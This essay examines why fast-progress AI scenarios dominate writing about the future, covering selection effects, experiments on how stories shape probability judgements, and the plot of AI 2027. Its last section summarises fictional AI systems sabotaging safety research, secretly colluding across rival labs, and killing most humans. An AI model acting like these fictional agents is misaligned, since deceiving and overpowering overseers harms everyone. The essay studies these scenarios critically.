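# Why fast-progress stories dominate writing about the future of AI

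## The claim and how it could be tested

Much of the writing about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), including stories, essays, forecasts and planning papers for governments, takes the form of scenarios. A scenario describes a course of future events, which its author may or may not offer as a prediction. In many of the best-known scenarios, AI systems improve rapidly, one laboratory leads while others race to catch up, and a crisis comes within a few years. Writers have also described futures in which AI spreads slowly through firms, schools and public offices, but they seldom tell these as stories. A common explanation is that fast progress makes a better plot. Other explanations also fit, including the possibility that fast progress is what will happen.

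### Two kinds of future

In one type of scenario about the future of AI, a company's AI systems become good enough to do AI research. They help build their successors, which work faster, and within a year or so the company has machines more capable than any human expert. A rival state tries to steal them. Politicians find out late and have weeks to respond. When each new ability arrives determines when almost everything else happens. AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known scenario of this type.

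Before a hospital could use the same systems, someone would have to show that they are safe for its patients, an insurer would have to agree to cover their mistakes, and the doctors would have to settle who signs for a decision. One hospital might manage this in a year and another in ten. Wages and staffing would change at different times in different towns, with no single turning point. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two researchers at Princeton, argue for a gradual future of this kind in their essay AI as Normal Technology (2025).

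*Lab vs. Life* compares the two texts and argues that they differ in where progress happens. In AI 2027 it happens in relative isolation inside a research laboratory, while in Narayanan and Kapoor's account it comes from constant interaction between research and practical use. Someone invents a training method, someone builds a product on it, and then people and firms adopt the product.

In a *pace-driven scenario*, the speed of AI capability gains determines most of what happens. In a *diffusion-led scenario*, the speed and manner of adoption determine most of what happens, whatever the capability gains. Diffusion means the spread of a technology's use among people, firms and institutions, and the changes they make to use it.

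Neither definition specifies a speed. A future in which AI research stalls next year and investors lose their money is still pace-driven, because the lack of capability gains determines what happens. Diffusion can also be quick. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a nationally representative US survey, taken less than two years after ChatGPT came out, in which 39.4% of people aged 18 to 64 said they used generative AI. The personal computer had reached only a little over half that share three years after it went on sale. But trying a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a hospital's procedures around one, so the figure is better evidence of initial use than of deep change.

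Capability and adoption can therefore move at different speeds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; it is integrated into widely used products; and it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. The review mainly concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It points out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, since they are predicting different things.

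The same review treats diffusion as "related but distinct" from takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Takeoff could be fast while diffusion is slow, with great progress inside laboratories that outsiders could hardly see. Firms could also adopt modest improvements quickly enough to transform the economy during a gradual takeoff, without any dramatic leap. Researchers disagree about how closely the two processes are linked. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. But software spreads over existing networks, and a capable enough AI system might help install itself, so Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that such delays will recur.

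### The claim in its strong form

Joshua Rothman of *The New Yorker* compared AI 2027 with AI as Normal Technology in his essay "Two Paths for A.I." (May 2025). He says that a story's shape influences its content, and that what is interesting can crowd out what is likely.

The argument does not depend on writers being dishonest. A story usually has a protagonist (the person, company, state or machine whose decisions move it forward), a sequence of events, and something at stake that is decided near the end. A race between laboratories has all of these. Slow adoption involves thousands of purchasing committees making mostly similar decisions. A writer who sets out to describe the most probable future may well abandon it halfway for one that works better as a story.

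The strong form of the claim is that diffusion-led futures are rare in print *because* they are hard to tell as stories. A Quartz article on AI researchers who expect neither utopia nor ruin makes a similar claim, that their views rarely break through because they lack "the dramatic appeal of salvation or extinction". Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) argues that bold claims are the best way to attract attention in technology, and gives AI 2027 as the example. Journalists are well placed to notice what readers pick up, but neither article measures how often a slow future fails to find an audience.

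Narayanan and Kapoor report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their essay quickly became the most influential thing either of them had done. An account of slow adoption can evidently reach a large public as an argument, which is a problem for the strong form of the claim. The narrower claim about stories may still hold.

### The arithmetic of selection

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because some items are likelier than others to reach print or to attract notice. Its size is easy to express. Take any two futures, A and B:

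*published odds of A against B = believed odds of A against B × selection ratio*

The selection ratio is how many times more likely A is than B to be written and read when people consider the two equally probable.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose authors as a group give a 25% chance to fast change, 50% to moderate change and 25% to slow change. Suppose also that stories about these futures are published at relative rates of 8, 2 and 1. Multiplying each probability by its rate gives 200, 100 and 25, for a total of 325. The published stories are then about 62% fast, 31% moderate and 8% slow (the total is 101% because of rounding). A reader who took these shares for the authors' beliefs would conclude that authors think fast change is eight times as likely as slow change, when they think the two are equally likely.

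The calculation does not run backwards without more information. All four rows below produce exactly the same bookshelf.

| Publication rates (fast : moderate : slow) | Authors' beliefs (fast / moderate / slow) | Published shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 62% / 31% / 8% | 62% / 31% / 8% |
| 2 : 1 : 1 | 44% / 44% / 11% | 62% / 31% / 8% |
| 8 : 2 : 1 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 62% / 31% / 8% |
| 40 : 10 : 1 | 12.5% / 25% / 62.5% | 62% / 31% / 8% |

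In the top row, authors write about the future they expect. In the bottom row, they mostly expect slow change but rarely write about it. A reader can't determine which row matches reality from published shares alone.

Statisticians know this problem from scientific journals, which prefer striking results. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, give each study with result *x* a probability *p(x)* of publication. The distribution of published results is then the original distribution multiplied by *p(x)* and divided by the average of *p(x)* over all studies. Doubling every *p(x)* would leave this distribution unchanged, so only the ratios between the probabilities matter, as in the example above.

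Andrews and Kasy estimate the ratios of publication probabilities from replications, in which researchers repeat a published experiment on new subjects. Without selection, a strong original result with a weak replication should be as common as the reverse. If journals select on the original result alone, any imbalance between the two equals the ratio of their publication probabilities. In experimental economics and psychology, Andrews and Kasy estimated that statistically significant results were over 30 times more likely to be published than insignificant ones. For research on minimum wages, they had no replications and had to assume that the true effects were unrelated to the studies' precision. There they estimated that significant findings of job losses were about 3 times as likely to be published as insignificant findings.

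Nobody can replicate a scenario. The closest substitute is a probability that the same author, or someone comparable, gave outside the story, such as in a survey or forecasting contest. But if an author's scenario is famous, their reputation is tied to it, which may influence their answers.

Selection ratios are easier to measure in the news, because there are records of how often the events occurred. Hannah Ritchie and two co-authors compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with mentions of them in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News in Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025). Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths and 7% of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, while cancer's share of deaths was about 6.5 times its share of coverage. Homicide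 therefore received roughly 280 times as much coverage per death as cancer. Terrorism killed 16 people that year, and its share of coverage was more than 18,000 times its share of deaths.

Our World in Data gives an explanation similar to Rothman's. A murder is new and has a named victim, whereas tomorrow's headline about heart disease would be the same as today's. The figures show that ratios far above the invented 8 do occur. They don't apply to AI scenarios, because those have different writers and readers with different purposes, and there is no equivalent of death records to compare the scenarios with.

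Even a perfect record of what authors believe would not show whether they are right. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of AI timelines, which found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had failed. They add that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. Agreement among forecasters who read one another is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones.

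### Four explanations and what each predicts

People explain the imbalance in four ways, and all four explanations can be true at once. Selection ratios multiply, so a ratio of 8 could combine a factor of 4 from fast-progress stories being easier to tell with a factor of 2 from commercial interest.

If fast-progress stories dominate mainly because they are easier to tell, the imbalance should depend on the form of the text. It should be large among single narratives and small among surveys, economic models and scenario sets (several contrasting scenarios that planners build together to avoid relying on one). People who expect slow adoption should mostly write essays. A story about adoption that had a protagonist and a sequence of dated events should spread about as widely as a story about a laboratory. This last prediction is the most useful because a single good case would partly test it.

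If interests instead explain why fast-progress stories dominate, the mix of futures should change with who writes, pays for and reads the stories, even when the form stays the same. There is some evidence that executives favor certain kinds of future. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) examined 14 texts by members of the AI business elite and found that ten described an almost utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress. The sample is small, and an executive can believe that technology drives progress while expecting customers to take decades to adopt it. Sarma and colleagues note that the firms investing the most in AI often make the most aggressive claims about timelines, so that spending and forecasts reinforce each other. This suggests that interests play a role, but a firm that sincerely expected fast progress would also invest heavily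 and say so.

Higher stakes could justify the attention even if fast progress were unlikely. Suppose a fast catastrophe has a 5% chance and would do 100 units of harm, while a slow disruption has a 50% chance and would do 4. The expected harms are 5 and 2, so a careful planner would spend more time on the catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments plan for AGI as they would for a war over Taiwan, comprehensively even if the probability is low. If this explains the attention, authors should readily admit that their scenarios have modest probabilities, and fast futures that turn out well should get no extra attention. Some authors openly choose scenarios for reasons besides likelihood. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios chosen "not only for plausibility" but also to provoke thought and improve policy.

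If stakes explain which risks get attention, slow disasters should get it too when they are bad enough. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* gives a reason to doubt that they do. Work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, has tended to favour dangers with a single origin and a concrete path to harm. Catastrophe could equally come from many interacting processes, most of which look too minor to deserve attention on their own. If that is correct, something besides stakes affects which risks get attention, though it need not be plot. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* suggests that concern about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, may largely reflect how hard the risk is to analyse, because even if the danger were small, nobody could become confident that it was.

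The remaining explanation is that authors write about fast progress because they expect it, and are right to. If so, the probability they give fast progress outside their stories should roughly match its share of published stories, and events should keep up with the scenarios' dates. This explanation deserves serious consideration. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* states that by 2026 AI systems already work with high autonomy and surpass experts in certain domains. But capability alone cannot settle the question, because a future paced by diffusion is compatible with any level of capability. The effects on firms and institutions would also have to arrive quickly.

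### What would count as dominating

Whether fast-progress stories dominate depends on what one counts. They may well dominate among widely read individual narratives, but they may not among all published scenarios, because scenario sets include slow futures by design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains four classes of scenario from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. All are judged plausible by 2030, and one is a stall in which capabilities remain largely unchanged. The British set likewise includes both a slowdown and a take-off. Counting each scenario once would give a stall scenario that few people have read the same weight as AI 2027. The categories would also have to be defined carefully, because the OECD's stall is a slow scenario but still a pace-driven one.

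Researchers have surveyed related material. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 59 papers from a decade of computer science, but they asked why researchers used scenarios and who helped build them. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes the large-scale study of AI discourse as a field that is still relatively small. It cites work on news coverage that proposed four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism (the view that technology should advance as fast as possible), immediate societal risks and balanced risks. None of these narratives separates capability from adoption. An online list, *60 possible futures*, includes any distinct future that its compiler considers at least 0.01% likely. Because an entry takes far less work to write than a story, the list doesn't show which futures people write about at length.

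The closest thing to a relevant count comes from Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and looked for the material, institutional and economic conditions behind each future. Almost none of the papers discussed these conditions. They mostly portrayed AI as a self-contained agent whose capabilities kept rising. The three researchers are open critics of this literature, and they attribute its influence partly to its dramatic plot and partly to companies that gain from the excitement. Their search terms included "human extinction" and "rogue AI", which makes the lack of institutional detail less surprising. The review covers one dramatic branch of academic writing, so it can't show what share of writing about AI's future that branch makes up.

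A proper count would need a sample of texts chosen without regard to drama, a judgement on whether capability or adoption drives events in each one, and some weighting by readership. Until someone makes such a count, the claim has to be tested on individual texts. Looking at who acts in a text and which events have dates helps show how easy the story is to tell. Looking at who gains from telling it helps show whether interests played a part. The probability an author gave the scenario helps separate a forecast from a warning about something unlikely. Each text's readership has to be recorded separately, because a future can be described in many texts and still reach hardly any readers.

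## Experiments on how stories change judgements of probability

Selection affects which futures people write about and notice. Reading a detailed story about one future can also distort people's judgement by making that future seem more likely than before. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly with stories unrelated to AI. In recent years, researchers have also given people headlines, essays and talks about AI and asked what they believed afterwards. These newer experiments mostly found small effects, and several expected effects did not appear.

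### Added detail and the conjunction rule

The probability that two events both happen cannot be higher than the probability of either one. Mathematicians call this the *conjunction rule* and write it P(A and B) ≤ P(B). Each event added to a story is another condition that must be met for the whole story to come true. Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with an 80% chance, and no step affects any other. The chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who finds every step convincing may feel fairly sure of the whole story, even though it is about twice as likely to fail as to come true.

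Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow the rule that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone. They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who worried about discrimination as a philosophy student. They then asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more probably a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller. Physicians made the same mistake in their own field. When 103 of them ranked a patient's likely symptoms, they put an unusual symptom combined with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone in an average of 91% of direct comparisons.

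Tversky and Kahneman also ran the test on forecasts. In 1982 they asked people to estimate the probability of events in the following year. Half saw only an outcome, and the other half saw the same outcome with a cause.

| Outcome in 1983 | Respondents | Outcome alone | Added cause | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 245 students | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
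| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 115 forecasters | 0.14% | A Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | The same forecasters | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

The forecasters were attending a professional congress in Istanbul. Most worked as analysts in industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their jobs. Adding the invasion of Poland to the scenario more than tripled their average estimate, from roughly 1 in 700 to 1 in 200, though an extra condition should have lowered it. (The averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few high answers.) Even with the added detail, the forecasters thought a diplomatic break was very unlikely.

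Tversky and Kahneman think a cause has this effect because people find it easier to judge how likely the outcome would be *if* the cause occurred, and that higher figure then raises their estimate of the two occurring together. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They told 115 students about a man chosen at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, only 29% of a new group made the same mistake. A story in which each event causes the next should therefore inflate a reader's estimate more than a list of separate predictions would.

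The Linda result has held up, though its size depends on the experiment's design. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, who rated on a six-point scale how probable it was that Linda was a bank teller (average 2.43) or a feminist bank teller (average 3.38). A second wave of the survey produced nearly the same gap. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) reviews attempts to explain the error away. In experiments that removed likely sources of confusion, the error rate dropped from over 80% to between 10% and 50%. It was typically between 20% and 40% when researchers asked for frequencies instead of probabilities. Part of the drop may come from the wording, since asking for a count avoids the several everyday meanings of "probable".

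These lower rates mostly come from people who could compare the two statements. The forecasters in Istanbul each saw only one version. A typical reader of a scenario also sees the invasion and the diplomatic break together, and never has to estimate the probability of the break alone. However, Tversky and Kahneman found that when 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated both statements, only 36% broke the rule. A reader who deliberately judges a scenario's outcome separately from the events leading to it might therefore avoid much of the error.

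### When multiplying the steps is unfair

Scenario writers can fairly object that the figure of 33% assumes independent steps, when steps in a story are often correlated. If AI systems become good at programming, they will probably also become useful for AI research, because the same advances help with both.

Suppose the world is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable to AI progress. Each of the five steps has a 95% chance in the favourable world and a 65% chance in the unfavourable one, so the average is still 80%. The chance that all five happen is then 77% in the favourable world and 12% in the unfavourable one, which averages to 44%, compared with 33% if the steps were independent. In the extreme case, a single cause determines all five steps, and the whole story is as likely as any one step.

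The gist of a story can also be right when some of its details are wrong. If a story has five independent steps, each 80% likely, the chance that at least four happen is about 74%. If the main outcome needs only four of the steps, and any four will do, it is more than twice as likely as the complete story. An author who predicts "something like this" is therefore much more likely to be right than one who predicts the whole plot. But a reader often can't tell which steps the outcome needs.

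In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) applied the multiplication to AI. They were answering a contest question about AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten conditions and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had been met. Their estimates included 60% for suitable algorithms, 16% for running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person, 60% for cheap robots and 70% for avoiding derailment by war. The product of all ten was 0.4%, while the contest's judges had put the probability at between about 10% and 45%.

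Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. They name two possible errors, which are overlooking parallel routes to the same result and using the ordinary probability of a step instead of its probability given the steps before it. They reply that their steps are generic enough to cover most routes, and that they adjusted for earlier successes. For example, they assume that a world on its way to such AI would build chip factories much faster than today's world, and would also face a higher risk of war.

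The answer is nonetheless very sensitive to small changes in the estimates. The ten figures give the same result as ten steps at about 58% each, while ten steps at 79% would give 10%. Few people can say whether an event that has never happened has a 58% or a 79% chance. The number of steps is also partly the analyst's choice. A long list of requirements can therefore make a future look too unlikely, whereas a well-connected plot can have the opposite effect.

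### Imagining an outcome, and forgetting the others

People may come to see an event as more likely just by imagining it, without reading anyone else's story. Earlier work had shown that people who explain a hypothetical event come to find it more likely, possibly because an explanation supplies causal links. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, suspected that ease of imagining was enough. He ran an experiment with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election, in which some imagined Jimmy Carter winning. Picturing a candidate's victory made it seem more likely.

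Later experiments extended this to events in people's own lives. In 1982 Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime, and they came to believe more strongly that these things could happen to them. The exercise also affected how they responded to later requests. Imagining an event repeatedly can strengthen the effect.

Ease of imagination also affects judgements of rare events. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes two experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder suspect whose DNA matched a sample from the crime and who claimed the match was a coincidence. Jurors gave this claim more weight when they could easily picture other people whose DNA would also match. Something similar could happen with AI futures, because one good story can help a reader picture a laboratory losing control of a machine, while a decade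 of delayed hospital procurement may stay abstract.

An account of one future also leaves out the alternatives. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a branching diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed some branches, people should have moved the missing probability to the category for all other problems, but they moved far too little. Splitting one branch into two made that kind of fault seem more important. Car mechanics had similar trouble noticing what was missing.

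Philip Tetlock led political experts through scenario exercises in which they split broad possibilities into more specific ones and judged each in turn. As they did so, their probabilities added up to more than 100%, he reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In a hypothetical example, someone gives fast AI progress a 30% chance and everything else 70%. Asked about four specific routes to fast progress, the same person finds each plausible and gives it 15%. Fast progress now has 60%, the alternatives still have 70%, and the total is 130%.

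The number of entries on a list can have the same influence. If a list has two futures that contain AGI and 20 that do not, a reader who treats every entry as equally likely starts at about 9% for AGI. With 20 AGI futures and two others, the same reader starts at about 91%, even though nothing about the world has changed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count it as a merit that their framework helps people enumerate the many futures in which progress is partial, but a framework that listed many routes to AGI would make AGI seem more likely. Published scenarios form such a list for anyone who learns about AI's future by reading, so the selection ratio could change what readers believe.

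### Absorption in stories

The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock studied how absorption in a story, which they called *transportation*, affects readers. In their experiments, published in 2000, readers who were more absorbed held beliefs closer to those the story implied and noticed fewer parts that seemed false. Labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made little difference. If that carries over to scenarios, an author's statement that a story is only an illustration may do little to limit its influence. But Green and Brock did not assign readers a level of absorption, and people who already share a story's outlook may find it easier to get absorbed.

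Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, came closer to separating absorption from other effects. People use their system to co-write stories about their own lives under a possible future. It uses a participant's circumstances to work out how that future would begin and affect them, then offers short continuations as they write. The researchers ran two preregistered experiments, meaning that they fixed their hypotheses and analyses in advance. One was about cuts to science funding, with 1,007 people, and the other was about a cyberattack on satellites, with 894. Some participants wrote about the risk, some read a ready-made story on the same topic, and some used the system to write about something unrelated.

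Writing about the risk made it feel closer to participants' own lives than the ready-made story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. It also raised support for action more than the ready-made story did, by 0.16 standard deviations on science funding and 0.54 on satellites. Personal closeness accounted for more of the change in attitudes than absorption did, but the researchers randomised neither, so this is a correlation.

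Feeling close to a risk is also different from thinking it probable. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured closeness and attitudes but not forecasts, so their experiments are better evidence that a future can be made to feel personal than that people think personal futures are more likely.

### Readers of AI scenarios

The largest experiments on AI used headlines. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered studies with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

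The headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one study and by 0.25 in another. The effect was 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They also acknowledge that the capability question may mix how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, so attention to one future does not seem to directly reduce attention to another, at least within a single sitting.

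Longer texts have produced less consistent results. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, in a packet that the researchers labelled "Doomsday". Afterwards the readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. But their views on whether AI would replace human workers showed little or no change, and the evidence was inconclusive on whether they changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the prediction closest to the packet's subject. The study compared only answers before and after reading, without a group that read something neutral.

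Hou and colleagues' main experiment bears on the idea that readers respond to a machine with a mind of its own. Another 718 people read explanatory articles about chatbots' underlying models or about recommendation systems. Half of the versions described the systems in human terms, as thinking and making decisions, and the other half avoided such language. The wording made little or no difference to most beliefs. A few human verbs don't turn a system into a character in a plot, but the result suggests that an AI protagonist's influence would have to come from the events around it.

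People's prior knowledge seems to matter more. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk, and Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments. Attendees' average estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent, rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and some attendees may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted.

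A randomised test also found no significant change in experts' views. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and randomly gave each of them one of four readings. One was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay about rapid progress towards superhuman AI. The baseline was a magazine article on AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. None of the readings significantly changed agreement with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". One participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect.

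A scenario can even shift beliefs about something it does not depict. In a pilot described in *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 members of an online group estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the US and China over the next century. About half of them first imagined being the US president and learning that a Chinese AI system had begun to improve itself rapidly. They had to decide whether to order a military strike, and 38% did so. This group's estimates of cooperation were 5 to 9 percentage points higher than the other group's. For example, its average for a robust joint pause in AI development was 19%, compared with 13%. The sample is far too small to rely on, but the result is the opposite of what a simple imagination effect would predict. Perhaps the participants inferred that such a dangerous situation would force the two governments to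 talk.

### Whether fast stories gain more than slow ones

None of these mechanisms depends on speed. A plausible cause should raise the judged probability of a story about slow adoption just as it did for the diplomatic break. In such a story, a court might hold a hospital liable for an AI system's mistake, which leads insurers to withdraw their cover, which in turn leads other hospitals to cancel their contracts. The mechanisms favour fast futures only if those futures are easier to make vivid or are the ones readers are offered.

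In March 2024 Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with 2,440 US adults, using short texts in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers in many professions. The texts said the technology would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 version significantly raised worry about losing jobs, possibly because readers found it more credible. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), which includes the study's abstract, adds that the three versions taken together increased concern about unemployment but did not change support for policies such as job retraining. The experiment is limited evidence about fast-progress stories, because the texts were hardly stories and readers today might find an early date easier to believe than readers did in 2024.

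Subjects close to ordinary life can also hold attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue from tests of campaign messages on 1,063 people that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They work on public campaigns, so they were trying to raise concern. Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment on science funding is perhaps stronger evidence, because its scenario was as bureaucratic as any account of slow adoption. The government cuts training grants, fewer specialists qualify, and a patient waits 14 months for an appointment. Participants still felt much closer to the problem after writing themselves into it. However, the system had to build a separate story for each participant, and a single published scenario can't be tailored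 to each reader.

Superintelligence stories may be easier to make vivid for a general audience. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a set of interviews with specialists, one scholar from the arts and humanities praised the "wonderful stories" in well-known books on the subject, but warned that a topic that is easy to talk about isn't necessarily where the greatest risk lies. This is one reader's observation. A fair comparison, which none of the experiments above made, would give some people a detailed fast scenario and others an equally detailed slow one, then ask both groups how likely each scenario is.

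Fast stories may have another advantage that has little to do with vividness. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios make an outcome produced by a chain of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as a plan failing. Slow change can often come about in many unlikely ways. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list five things that could derail AI: regulation, delay caused by AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression. They give each a 5% to 30% chance, but on their figures the chance that at least one occurs is about 62%.

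In the earlier example, fast change needs five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, so it has a 33% chance overall and slower change has a 67% chance. But a writer has to choose a particular story. The story in which all five steps succeed has a 33% chance, while the one in which only the third step fails, for example, has a chance of about 8%. An author who picks the most likely story will therefore write about fast change, even while believing that slower change is twice as likely overall. This result depends on each step being likely to succeed. If each had a 40% chance, the most likely story would be the one in which all five fail.

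## AI 2027 and AI 2040: two scenarios by the same group

An author who follows the most likely path can end up describing a faster future than they expect, and this seems to have happened with *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the arrival of AGI in the year they considered most likely. Their median dates, which AGI was as likely to arrive before as after, were somewhat later.

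Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher, and his team is called the AI Futures Project. In July 2026 it published a second long scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, in which governments hold back superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every field) until 2040. Much the same people wrote both scenarios, so comparing them gives some idea of how much a gripping story about AI depends on fast progress.

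### The plot and its parts

AI 2027 opens in mid-2025. Its first five chapters each cover several months, and the next ten go through January to October 2027 one month at a time. The protagonist is a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. It trains models numbered from Agent-0 to Agent-5. The numbers show readers how far the technology has come, as does a multiplier for how much AI speeds up the company's research. In early 2026, Agent-1 helps OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. By September 2027, Agent-4 has made this work about 50 times faster, or about a year of progress every week.

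In Kokotajlo and colleagues' story, OpenBrain's main rival is a Chinese company called DeepCent. In February 2027, China steals the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model. In September, OpenBrain finds signs that Agent-4 has been sabotaging safety research so that it can make its successor loyal to itself. A whistleblower leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*. With DeepCent only two months behind, a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

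The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins the trust of politicians and generals, and by 2029 the American and Chinese AIs have secretly made a deal. Their joint successor kills almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against carrying on. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains models whose reasoning people can read, and the United States and China sign a treaty in July 2028. Poverty and many diseases disappear, though a tiny group of people controls the AIs.

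These are familiar parts of a thriller, but there is usually a forecasting argument for them too. Max Harms, an early critic of the scenario, thought the team was too quick to assume a single leading company when several might race side by side. The team replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a round-up of early responses, that most industries have a technological leader, and that if AI research speeds up enough, a lead of a few months becomes a large gap in capability. On this view, the story has a protagonist because progress is fast. If progress were slower, the same lead would matter less, and a writer would have more trouble deciding whom to follow.

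The discovery of Agent-4's sabotage is harder to justify as a forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit in a footnote that such scheming could very plausibly go unnoticed. But without the discovery there would be no memo, leak or vote, and the story would have nowhere to split. The researcher Wei Dai also asked why such a capable system, once caught, would let people cut its copies off from one another without resisting. Kokotajlo replied that he had thought of this before publication but left the story unchanged because there were a few ways it could make sense. For instance, Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or the committee might act before Agent-4 noticed. This is a reasonable argument that the scene is possible, but it doesn't show that the scene is the most likely outcome.

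### Where jobs and adoption appear

The two endings and the shared opening have 35 dated chapters between them. Sorting these by main subject gives the following result.

| Part of AI 2027 | Dated chapters | Mainly adoption, jobs or daily life | Mixed | Mainly capability, security, rivalry or political control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 15 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Race ending | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
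| Slowdown ending | 15 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Total | 35 | 4 | 3 | 28 |

Another reader might classify a chapter or two differently, but adoption would still be the main subject of only a small minority of chapters. Before the split, the two adoption chapters are "AI Takes Some Jobs" (late 2026) and "The Cheap Remote Worker" (July 2027). In the first, junior software engineers struggle to find work while people who can manage teams of AIs do very well, and 10,000 people protest in Washington. In the second, OpenBrain releases a cheap version of Agent-3, companies almost stop hiring programmers, and one in ten Americans considers an AI a close friend.

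AI 2027 puts some of its most striking details about adoption in the notes. According to a note to the chapter about the leaked memo, by October 2027 AI does 25% of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, yet unemployment has risen by only 1% in a year. A scenario focused on diffusion could spend its whole length explaining how both came to be true.

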